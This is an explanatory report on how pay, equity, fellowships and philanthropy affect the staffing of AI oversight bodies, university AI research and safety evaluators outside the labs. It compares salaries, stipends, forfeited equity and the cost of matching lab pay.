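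Low pay, the citizenship rule and slow hiring also compound each other. In an example with invented figures, 200 people have the skills for a job at the AI Office. Half would accept the pay, a quarter of those are EU citizens, and 40% of the remaining 25 take other work before an offer arrives, which leaves 15 candidates. A raise that persuaded three quarters of the original 200 to accept the pay would leave about 22. Halving the losses from delay instead would leave 20, and dropping only the citizenship rule would leave 60. Pal said that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small. If that is right, the citizenship rule may exclude more candidates than the AI Office's salaries do.

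The rule also puts the AI Office at a disadvantage in competing with Britain, because AISI can hire French or German researchers from Brussels but the AI Office can't normally hire British or American ones from London. The AI Office did, however, recruit Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

Pay probably matters more for keeping specialists than these comparisons suggest. Slow hiring and nationality rules stop mattering once someone has the job, but employees can compare their salary with a lab's every year. The AI Office's contract agents also have to leave after six years unless they find another kind of EU post. Any contract agents remaining from the 27 technology specialists the office recruited in 2024 will reach that limit around 2030, when they will be among the most experienced AI regulators in Europe.

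## What has the pay gap cost universities, and how have they responded?

About 20% of new AI PhDs took academic jobs in 2022, half the share in 2011. Researchers who leave universities for companies publish less than half as much as they otherwise would. Some of those leaving are professors who used to test the labs' models from outside. Pay is one reason they leave, but access to computing power may matter just as much, and no study has separated the two. Universities have mostly responded by letting professors work for a lab part-time or while on leave, which keeps some of them on the faculty but makes them less independent of the companies.

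### How universities set pay

American professors usually negotiate their salaries individually with a dean or head of department, when they join and when another employer makes them an offer. Computer scientists therefore already earn more than historians. But universities pay these salaries mainly from tuition fees, public funding and income from past gifts, none of which grows when Meta raises its offers. Grants don't help much either, because the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of American computer science, normally covers no more than two months of a professor's salary a year.

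Universities pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers mostly from grants and teaching budgets. A professor whose grant provides $160,000 a year for stipends can support four students at $40,000 each or three at about $53,000, so raising stipends shrinks the research group.

Universities that raise pay only for AI faculty run into the same problem as nonprofits, because statisticians and electrical engineers who teach as many students will soon ask for raises too.

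The best figures come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to confidential US records of their jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021. Pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities (in 2015 dollars). The typical gain from moving was much smaller, with researchers who went to industry ending up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Most people who left in those years therefore did not leave for millions of dollars in shares, though the data stop before the pay rises that followed ChatGPT.

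### Who leaves

The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). The share going to universities fell from 41.6% to 20%, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Stanford's AI Index. Unless the total number of new AI PhDs roughly doubled, universities recruited fewer of them than before.

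*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a gentler decline among computer scientists in general. Among the 150,000 researchers it followed worldwide, the share of PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. The share at six big technology companies doubled to 11%. The six include Google's parent company and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study provides little evidence about the newest labs.

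Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether companies pick out the most promising people. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects, so the researchers could compare authors whose first submission was accepted with similar authors whose paper had similar scores but was rejected. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies three years later by 9.4 percentage points. The effect was almost entirely among men. Women with an accepted paper were instead more likely to get a tenure-track job.

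*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) also found that departures are concentrated among young, highly cited scholars. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that, in that paper's model, a researcher about five years into their career whose work was among the most cited was 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. That ratio compares two extremes, and the veteran's chance of moving is so low that even 100 times that chance may not be high.

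Akcigit and colleagues report that the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, about half of a group of young researchers would leave within ten years. Some of them are doctoral students and postdocs who never planned to stay in academia, so this doesn't mean universities would lose half of their young professors. But about 70% of the people who left were still in industry five years later.

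Senior departures are fewer but more visible. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) used thousands of LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. One did so in 2004, 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. By then, at universities that lost AI professors, those leaving accounted for almost 19% of citations to the AI professors in the sample, up from about 5% a decade earlier.

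*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by *The Information*, suggests that departures sped up again in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, in July. Both had worked on DecodingTrust, a 2023 set of external tests for bias, privacy leaks and other faults in OpenAI's models.

### What happens to their research

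Two of these studies measured researchers' output after they left academia. People who change jobs may differ from people who stay, so both studies compared those who left with researchers who had moved to another academic job.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Any employer outside universities | Six big technology companies |
| Comparison group | Researchers moving between universities | Researchers moving to tenure-track jobs |
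| Papers per year | 64% fewer after three years | 57% fewer after five years |
| Other changes | About six times as many patents | AI papers down 46%, other computer science papers down 65% |

The estimates are close even though the data and destinations differ, so the fall in publishing is probably real. Miserocchi and colleagues put the total loss at about 1,050 AI papers a year, plus 1,978 in the rest of computer science. They warn that this is too high if people published more than usual just before leaving to attract an offer. Even if the estimate is right, 1,050 papers a year is small compared with the more than 4,000 preprints a month that researchers in the field were posting by mid-2025, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026).

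Which topics lose papers may matter more than how many papers are lost. Security and robotics were among the areas where researchers who moved to industry cut their publishing most. Academics in these areas often check whether products are safe, and Miserocchi and colleagues worry that the moves leave fewer independent people to do this. They have the same worry about software engineering, which produces the tools for finding errors in code. A security researcher at a lab may still find as many flaws, but the company decides whether to disclose them.

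Moves to industry have also produced some of the field's most useful public research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and anyone could build on it. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to the big companies became more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations, though they published less overall. These gains could outweigh the loss of many ordinary papers.

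Jurowetzki and colleagues found the opposite, that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. Both results may be right. Miserocchi and colleagues looked for highly cited papers only among papers that had been cited at least once, and a company that publishes little may release mostly its best work. The average across everything a researcher writes could still fall.

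The more hopeful evidence is also getting old, because it comes largely from years when companies published freely. Companies' share of papers at five large AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). A professor who joins a frontier lab now will probably publish less than one who joined Google in 2016, so estimates based on earlier moves may understate what the public loses.

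### Students and future evaluators

Departing professors also stop teaching, or teach less. Gofman and Jin measured the effect on students by counting the AI start-ups founded by graduates of 84 universities. When a university lost an unusually large share of its tenured AI professors (one standard deviation more than average), nearly 5% fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later became AI founders. Their start-ups also raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million each. Departures in the three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because those students had already had a chance to learn from the professors.

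Gofman and Jin ruled out several other explanations. A local economic slump is an unlikely cause, since 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. Start-ups in other parts of information technology did not suffer, and the universities still attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships. The most likely remaining explanation is that students learned less about advanced AI.

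The effect on start-ups is small. The 84 universities together produced about 56 AI founders a year, so a 5% drop at all of them would mean about three fewer a year. But students who learn less about advanced AI are also less prepared to evaluate it, and METR and AISI choose from a much smaller group of people than investors do.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that if professors and students keep joining AI labs, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those labs build. Bharat Chandar works at Stanford and Kevin Frazier at the University of Texas, and both have watched colleagues leave for what they call the "Silicon Tower". They point out that very few people see the most advanced AI. Lab employees use models months ahead of the public ones, and at OpenAI the median researcher's agents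 do the equivalent of 3.1 days of human work for every day the researcher works. That advantage makes lab employees more productive and more powerful.

This argument is convincing about teaching and independent criticism, since lab employees don't usually train doctoral students and can rarely criticise their employer in public. It is weaker about knowledge of the newest models, because a professor who turns down OpenAI still can't use its unreleased models. Keeping people in universities would therefore not by itself close the gap that Chandar and Frazier describe. Labs also train people who later work in oversight. Beth Barnes, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano all worked at OpenAI before they moved to METR, AISI and the US testing centre. But this depends on people being willing to leave the labs, and it doesn't train the next generation of students.

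### Pay or computing power?

Professors who explain their moves tend to cite computing power. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind because safety research on frontier models needs data, computing power and a budget to match. In 张's account, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist still at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Like other public explanations, these may understate the role of pay.

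The timing of departures doesn't show whether researchers left for pay or for computing power. In the data from Akcigit and colleagues, top industry pay began rising sharply around 2012, when neural networks started winning image recognition contests. After 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, the rate at which young researchers moved to large, long-established companies rose by 46%, while moves to other companies stayed flat. The large companies had the most computing power and could also pay the most.

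Economists are a useful comparison because much of their work needs little computing. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek have joined Anthropic and Alex Imas has joined Google. Something other than computing power must have attracted them, but it could just as easily have been the companies' data or the importance of the problem as the pay.

A better test may come from New York, where a group of universities is building Empire AI, a shared AI computing system that gives their researchers more computing power without raising their pay. If these universities start losing fewer people than similar ones in other states, a lack of computing power was probably a large part of the problem.

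### Joint appointments and industry leave

A joint appointment lets a professor work for a company and a university at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often allowed this for established academics before ChatGPT's release. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's sample, 70 kept a university post.

When a professor works part-time at a lab, the university keeps a teacher it would otherwise lose, and a professor with tenure can quit the lab without losing a livelihood. But the lab's pay is a strong reason to stay. Suppose a professor with a university salary of $180,000 works one day a week at a lab for a fifth of the $1.3 million that an average Anthropic employee costs. The lab would pay about $260,000, more than the university does. The professor would also have to keep the lab's secrets, and might hesitate to publish a damaging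 study of its models.

The pay gap also affects students. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied AI papers that came with code and found that teams mixing academics and company researchers did better than purely academic ones, with both their papers and their software. But the mixed teams also leaned towards the companies' questions and ways of working. A student in such a team may get a better start to a career but be less likely to study topics the company doesn't want examined.

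Smaller second jobs are becoming more common. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. Their data exclude most consulting, so the true figures are higher.

Industry leave lets a professor work full-time for a company, often for a year or two, while the university holds the post open. Jones, Imas and Korinek are all on leave. In principle they will bring back knowledge that no outsider has, but Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. While a professor is away, the department may be unable to hire a permanent replacement.

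Professors lose much of their independence while on leave at an AI company. They are company employees but keep their university titles, so a reader could easily mistake their papers on the economics of AI for independent work. After the leave ends, they can criticise the company again, except about anything confidential, but they may still own its shares.

People who resign without a right to return find it harder to come back. European universities judge applicants largely by their publications, which makes it difficult to rejoin after working in industry (SwissCore's *The AI Talent Equation*). Someone who has published 64% fewer papers for several years will look weak by that measure, even if they have the experience a university needs. Universities could count unpublished lab work in hiring decisions at little expense, though they would need some way to check it.

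### Endowed chairs and salary supplements

An endowed chair is a professorship that a donor funds with a large gift. The university invests the money and spends perhaps 4.5% of it each year, so a gift of $5 million provides about $225,000 a year. Matching Anthropic's average share grants would add $800,000 a year to a professor's pay, which would require an endowment of nearly $18 million. Gofman and Jin counted an average of seven AI professors per university, and raising pay by that much for all seven would require about $124 million.

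Schneier and Sanders note that some of the money for higher academic salaries could come from the same billionaires who back the big technology companies. A donor can't dismiss a tenured professor, so an endowed chair should make its holder more independent, but the university may become less independent if it wants another gift.

Universities can avoid that problem by paying salary supplements from their own budgets, but professors usually get them by showing the dean an outside offer. This rewards professors for staying on good terms with the labs, because a critic whom no lab would hire has less bargaining power, however good their research is.

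Schneier and Sanders want universities to stop competing for stars and instead raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, while limiting raises for well-known professors. The $800,000 in the example above would give 40 junior researchers an extra $20,000 each, without tying any of them to a donor or a lab. The money would also reach the age group that leaves most often. But a postdoc whose pay rose from $50,000 to $70,000 would still earn only a quarter of METR's lowest advertised researcher salary. The raise might help people afford to stay, but few people with a lab offer would turn it down for an extra $20,000.

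### Public computing and a different role

Publicly funded computing power does the least harm to researchers' independence, because they owe nothing to a lab. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models (Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*). However, companies donated part of the pilot's computing power, so the pilot was not fully independent of them.

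Empire AI is a $500 million project. Its permanent building at the University at Buffalo should open in late summer 2028 (University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026)). If the project served 1,000 researchers for ten years, it would cost $50,000 per researcher a year, compared with the roughly $552,000 of AI, at list prices, that OpenAI's median researcher was using in the autumn of 2026. Taufer and colleagues warn that buying chips once is not enough, because chips soon become obsolete and researchers also need training and support staff.

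Shared computers could support a lot of useful research on smaller models, but they can't give academics access to the labs' unreleased models. Taufer and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to help potential competitors.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should instead concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a check on private interests. The dean of a new computing and AI college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison similarly says universities should be a "counterbalance" to industry (WisBusiness, *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry*, 2026).

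This is cheaper than building frontier models, but universities would still compete with the labs for staff. They would also need models to evaluate. Schneier and Sanders praise Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Academics can examine every part of it, including its training data, but it is not meant to match frontier models, so studying it won't reveal dangerous abilities that appear only in those models.

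## Do fellowships and philanthropy narrow the gap?

Donors could afford to close the gap in base salary. Raising the base salaries of 500 researchers outside the labs to lab levels would cost roughly $140 million a year, which is small compared with the fortunes people have made from AI shares. Fellowships do much less to close the gap, because they usually last a few months and afterwards people face the same choice of employers. Much of the potential donor money also comes from the labs or their shareholders, which creates a potential conflict of interest if it pays the people who check the labs.

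Donors can fund stipends, grants to organizations, and government placements, but only the grants change what a permanent job outside the labs pays. A stipend supports a newcomer for a few months while they learn the work. A grant to a group such as METR can raise the salaries of people who already do it. A placement puts a specialist in a government office at a donor's expense.

### What the fellowships pay

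MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the best-known research fellowship. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on a project with a mentor from a lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS is offering a $19,200 stipend plus free housing and food. The stipend is 28% higher than the $15,000 offered for the summer of 2026. Fellows can also apply to continue for six to 12 months on $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants succeed, according to MATS.

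The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has paid much more. Anthropic offered its 2026 safety fellows $3,850 a week and is offering $4,615 a week to the economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory, lists two smaller programmes, LASR Labs in London and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley.

The table converts each stipend to a yearly rate, with pounds at $1.34.

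| Programme | Length | Stipend | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 | $80,400 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing and food | $83,200 |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | $92,160 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $100,800 |
| Anthropic, safety | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $200,200 |
| Anthropic, economics and policy | 4 months | $4,615 a week | $239,980 |

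Few fellows earn these amounts over a whole year. Someone who spends 12 weeks at MATS and the next three months applying for jobs earns $19,200 in about half a year. But the MATS rate leaves out free housing and food, and rent in Berkeley is high. If these benefits are worth $3,000 a month, the yearly rate is closer to $119,000.

Anthropic's fellowship rate of $200,200 a year is slightly more than AISI pays permanent staff at its top technical level, though fellows need no PhD or published papers. In London, the older stipend was £2,310 a week, or about £120,000 a year. The January 2027 stipend is £3,440 a week, or almost £179,000 a year, compared with AISI's maximum of £145,000. OpenAI pays a similar rate to its residents, who spend six months training for its own research. They earned $210,000 a year in 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from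 the ground up* (2025).

Computing budgets are fairly generous too. Each month, Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 for computing, and MATS gives fellows on its technical tracks up to $16,000. Over a year that would be $180,000 to $192,000, about a third of the value of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher was using in the autumn of 2026.

Many people want these fellowship places. The cleverhack directory cites an estimate that the Anthropic programme accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. METR still struggles to hire because it mostly needs people who can already do the work.

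### Do the programmes staff oversight bodies or the labs?

Anthropic's programme is partly a recruitment scheme. The company told applicants for its 2026 cohorts that it wanted people interested in a full-time job there. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. That is perhaps 60 or 70 people, more than twice METR's whole technical staff.

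This is a cheap way for Anthropic to hire. Four months of stipend and computing cost about $125,000 per fellow. If 35% of fellows join, the company spends about $360,000 per recruit, not counting its mentors' time. That is less than a third of what an average employee costs it in a year, and the company has already watched each recruit work for four months.

The programme, which began with 10 to 15 safety fellows, has also expanded beyond safety. By June 2026 it had five streams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, a training method labs use to make models more capable. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes these changes and reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received job offers.

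Still, most fellows don't end up at Anthropic, and the company has paid to train some people who now work on safety elsewhere. Some of its mentors have left too. Of those it listed for the 2026 cohorts, Joe Benton has since joined METR and Collin Burns briefly ran the US testing centre.

MATS is independent of the labs, but its fellowships often lead to jobs at them, according to the cleverhack directory. This is unsurprising, since many of the mentors work at labs. MATS has trained 631 people, and 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That figure includes both jobs on labs' safety teams and jobs at AISI, so it doesn't show how many alumni work for oversight bodies.

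MATS probably does more for oversight through the organisations its alumni start. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up. One of these, Apollo Research, tests whether frontier models deceive their users.

A figure like 75% is also weak evidence of the fellowship's own effect, since many of the people MATS selects would have gone into AI safety anyway. Miserocchi and colleagues' method would give a better estimate. MATS's mentors rank their applicants, so a researcher could compare where those who just got in and those who just missed out were working three years later.

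OpenAI's newer safety fellowship began on September 14, 2026 and runs until February 5, 2027, so its first fellows have yet to choose their next jobs. OpenAI (2026) promised them a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, but no access to its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* contrasted the announcement with the company's closure of three internal teams: the team on controlling superhuman AI (May 2024), AGI Readiness (October 2024) and Mission Alignment (February 2026). Outside fellows can do good research on public models, but unlike those teams, they can't examine an unreleased model and object to its release.

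High stipends may even make oversight jobs harder to fill. A Level 4 job at AISI pays about £90,000, which would be a raise for a MATS fellow. But if a London fellow left Anthropic's program for that job, their rate of pay would fall by a quarter from the older stipend, or by half from the January 2027 stipend.

Longer posts avoid some of these problems. MATS's new residency, described in *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months of independent research, with no fixed limit on computing. The top of that range almost equals the bottom of METR's. MATS will take up to 30 residents a year. If 30 residents each stayed for a year at the middle of the range, their pay would total $6.6 million.

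Anthropic has also opened a residency for experienced professors, company founders and senior engineers. It lasts up to six months and pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The company's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position offers philosophers, economists and lawyers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of testing how well Claude reasons in their fields. Even the lower figure is more than many professors in those subjects earn in nine months.

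### Placements in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. Its 2026 fellows get $113,000 for a year, with the possibility of a second, and junior fellows get $37,500 for six months, according to Grantable, a database of grants. Horizon adds $15,000 towards health care. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a cohort size of 27 and more than 150 people placed in total.

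TechCongress does similar work, but only in Congress, and has separate fellowships for early-career and mid-career technologists. Its fellows choose a member's office or a committee and report to a senior staff member there (TechCongress, 2026).

A placement gets around the limits on government salaries because the office doesn't have to pay the fellow from its own budget. Placements are also cheap, since paying 27 Horizon fellows $113,000 each, plus health care, costs about $3.5 million a year before training and administration. More than 90% of Horizon's alumni move into full-time policy or government jobs, so the programme seems to lead people into public service.

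But these fellowships mostly place people in policy jobs. A fellow in a Senate office might help write a law requiring audits of AI companies, but the auditors would still have to find engineers to do the work. The fellowships also postpone the pay problem, since anyone who stays in government afterward earns a government salary.

### Who the donors are

Coefficient Giving has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the past decade. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2025, when it was still named Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. It also gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Longterm Wiki lists a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. That would cover stipends and health care for a 27-person cohort for more than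 three years.

Schmidt Sciences, founded by Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Most such grants go to university groups, where they create posts for students and postdocs but rarely raise anyone's pay, because universities set the salaries.

Some support doesn't pay salaries. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Credits are useful to someone who already has a salary, and they cost the company less than their face value.

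AISI's Alignment Project pays researchers at universities and nonprofits to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from the British government and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund does not change the salaries of AISI's own staff.

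The OpenAI Foundation could give far more than any of these. It controls OpenAI, and when the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the shares and committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI risks. So far, its People-First AI Fund has supported quite different causes. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits that provide social services, arts and journalism, an average of about $307,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products.

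Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matches some of its employees' donations. Pledged money isn't necessarily given, though, and these donors also care about other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. The company itself has committed $150 million to pay 1,000 early-career people to spend a year helping American nonprofits use Claude (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026)). That is $150,000 per fellow, including training costs.

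### What would it cost to match lab pay for 500 researchers?

Suppose 500 researchers work on AI safety outside the labs and earn $150,000 on average, about the middle of AISI's range for senior technical staff. A reasonable figure for a lab salary is $425,000, which is the middle of the range for Anthropic's residency and close to the $430,000 average from the labs' visa filings. The other two targets in the table add the average yearly share grants at Anthropic ($800,000) and OpenAI ($1.5 million) to that salary.

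| Target | Pay per researcher | Raise per researcher | Yearly cost for 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab base salary | $425,000 | $275,000 | $137.5 million |
| Plus Anthropic's average shares | $1,225,000 | $1,075,000 | $537.5 million |
| Plus OpenAI's average shares | $1,925,000 | $1,775,000 | $887.5 million |

The cost depends a good deal on what the 500 earn now. Matching base salary costs $112.5 million if they average $200,000 and $162.5 million if they average $100,000. Employers' payroll taxes would add to all these totals. If everyone worked for American nonprofits, the tax on pay above $1 million would add $24 million to the Anthropic row and $97 million to the OpenAI row.

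Existing safety budgets are too small to pay for the base-salary raise. The Schmidt Sciences grants would cover less than a month of it, and either the whole Alignment Project fund or Coefficient Giving's $40 million would cover a little over three months. But Anthropic's budget for putting Claude fellows in nonprofits would cover a full year.

A permanent solution would need an endowment of about $3.1 billion, which would pay out $137.5 million a year at a 4.5% spending rate. That is 1.3% of the $232 billion in equity that Anthropic's employees held at the IPO price. Matching OpenAI's share grants would take an endowment of nearly $20 billion, or 8.5% of that equity. Anthropic's employees could fund either endowment if enough of them chose to donate.

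It is less certain that this would be a good use of the money. Most of it would go to people who already do the work for less, as in the earlier example of a nonprofit with 25 staff. The labs could also respond by raising their offers. Anthropic alone spends about $137.5 million a week on its employees. Civil service rules would stop AISI and the EU AI Office from passing most of the money on to their staff.

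### Money that comes from lab shares

The most obvious source of $3 billion also raises doubts about independence. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from a foundation that holds $120 million of one lab's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. The evaluator publishes a report showing that the lab's new model is dangerous, and the shares fall by half. The foundation can now give only $3 million, so publishing the report costs the evaluator 30% of its budget. The evaluator's staff know this before they publish, even if nobody at the foundation ever complains.

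Selling the shares solves that part of the problem. If the foundation had sold them on the day it received them and bought a broad mix of investments, the report would barely have affected its income. Donors can do much the same through a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants after giving up ownership of the money. But future gifts would still depend on the share price, because donors have less to give when it falls. Anthropic's staff also can't yet sell most of their shares.

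A subtler worry is that donors' beliefs influence which groups get money. A donor who made a fortune at Anthropic probably believes that a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does. Such a donor may gladly fund better testing but be much less willing to fund a group that wants to stop Anthropic altogether. This can affect the field even if no evaluator changes a finding, because the groups that donors dislike stay small.

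*Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding Horizon fellows who advised congressional offices on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards rules that suited the leading labs. Horizon replied that its funders had no say in choosing fellows or in where they worked.

The Alignment Project's main safeguard is also to keep donors out of grant decisions. OpenAI said its contribution would fund more of the projects that AISI's existing process had already approved, and would not influence that process. This protects individual grants quite well but does less to protect AISI's independence as a tester, because AISI evaluates the models of companies that help fund its grants programme.

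METR goes further and refuses money from AI companies and their staff. Outsiders can easily check this rule, but it would be hard to apply strictly across the field. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the two best-known funders outside the labs, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An evaluator that turned down everyone with such a connection would have few large donors left.

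A single irrevocable gift to an endowment with independent trustees would probably protect evaluators best. The trustees could sell the shares as soon as the rules allowed, and they would never have to ask the donors for more. The donors would still have some influence at the start over who the trustees are and which kinds of work the endowment may support.

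## Why can lab equity keep people from joining oversight bodies?

Anyone who leaves a lab normally loses their unvested equity, whatever they do next. Vested shares create a conflict of interest because their owner gets richer when the lab does well, so an oversight body may require that person to sell them before judging the lab. Forfeiture tends to cost recent recruits the most, while the conflict of interest mainly affects early employees, whose shares have largely vested. Anthropic's stock market listing makes the conflict easier to fix because its staff can gradually sell their shares, but it doesn't prevent forfeiture.

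### What a researcher forfeits

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $2 million in restricted stock units that vest in equal monthly amounts over four years. The researcher leaves for the US testing centre after 18 months, when 37.5% of the grant has vested.

| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole grant | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Vested after 18 months | $750,000 | $2,250,000 |
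| Forfeited | $1,250,000 | $3,750,000 |

The forfeited shares are pay for work the researcher hasn't done yet, so the researcher is giving up future income. Over the remaining 30 months, that income is $500,000 a year before tax, or $1.5 million a year if the share price has tripled. A new recruit with a $2 million grant would get only $500,000 a year in shares for the same job, so comparing today's job offers understates how much someone gives up by leaving after a steep rise in the share price. At the ordinary federal pay ceiling of $197,200 in 2026, the researcher would have to work for 19 years to earn the $3.75 million forfeited at the tripled price.

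An employee who moves to a rival lab forfeits the same shares, but the rival can grant new ones to make up for them, which METR and the testing centre can't do because they have no shares to grant.

Waiting for everything to vest rarely works either, because companies often give staff more grants. Someone who received $2 million in equity at the start of every year would have $5 million unvested just after the fourth grant, even if the share price never changed.

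Many companies also have a cliff, a minimum period (usually a year) before any equity vests. With a one-year cliff, the researcher in the example would get nothing by leaving after 11 months and $500,000 by leaving after 12. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, cited this as a reason to believe his warning. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An oversight body would value that credibility, but few people can afford to give up their equity to gain it.

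### Vested shares in a private company

Even vested equity can be hard to keep. At many start-ups, people who leave have 90 days to exercise their vested options or lose them. Someone with 50,000 options at an exercise price of $10 would have to pay $500,000 to exercise them. If each share were worth $60, they could also owe income tax on the $2.5 million gain, with no market in which to sell the shares.

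Private companies often hand over the shares promised by restricted stock units only after the employee has worked for a set time and the company has gone public or been sold. A former employee may therefore hold valuable units that they can't sell, which an ethics officer would still count as a financial interest.

Employees can sell shares in a tender offer only when the company chooses to hold one, and they may not want to sell. Mehta's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* reports that buyers in Anthropic's 2026 tender offer wanted more shares than employees were willing to sell. A researcher who sold everything then to take an oversight job would have missed the later rise in the price, and no government or nonprofit compensates people for such losses.

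In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

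Those terms would have been a serious problem for an oversight body even if nobody had lost any equity, because an evaluator who has promised never to criticise OpenAI can't report honestly on its models.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's October 2026 filing began the process of letting staff sell their shares on any ordinary trading day. Most of the shares are still under a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. Current and former employees could sell 10% from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Other restricted shares become saleable 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the document that offers the shares to investors.

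MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts those dates between December 15 and February 2, and the expected release of another 1.7 billion shares just after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Further releases follow later earnings reports over the next year. The winter dates probably apply mainly to investors, since Fore said the employees' next release, of 35%, would come after the 2026 results.

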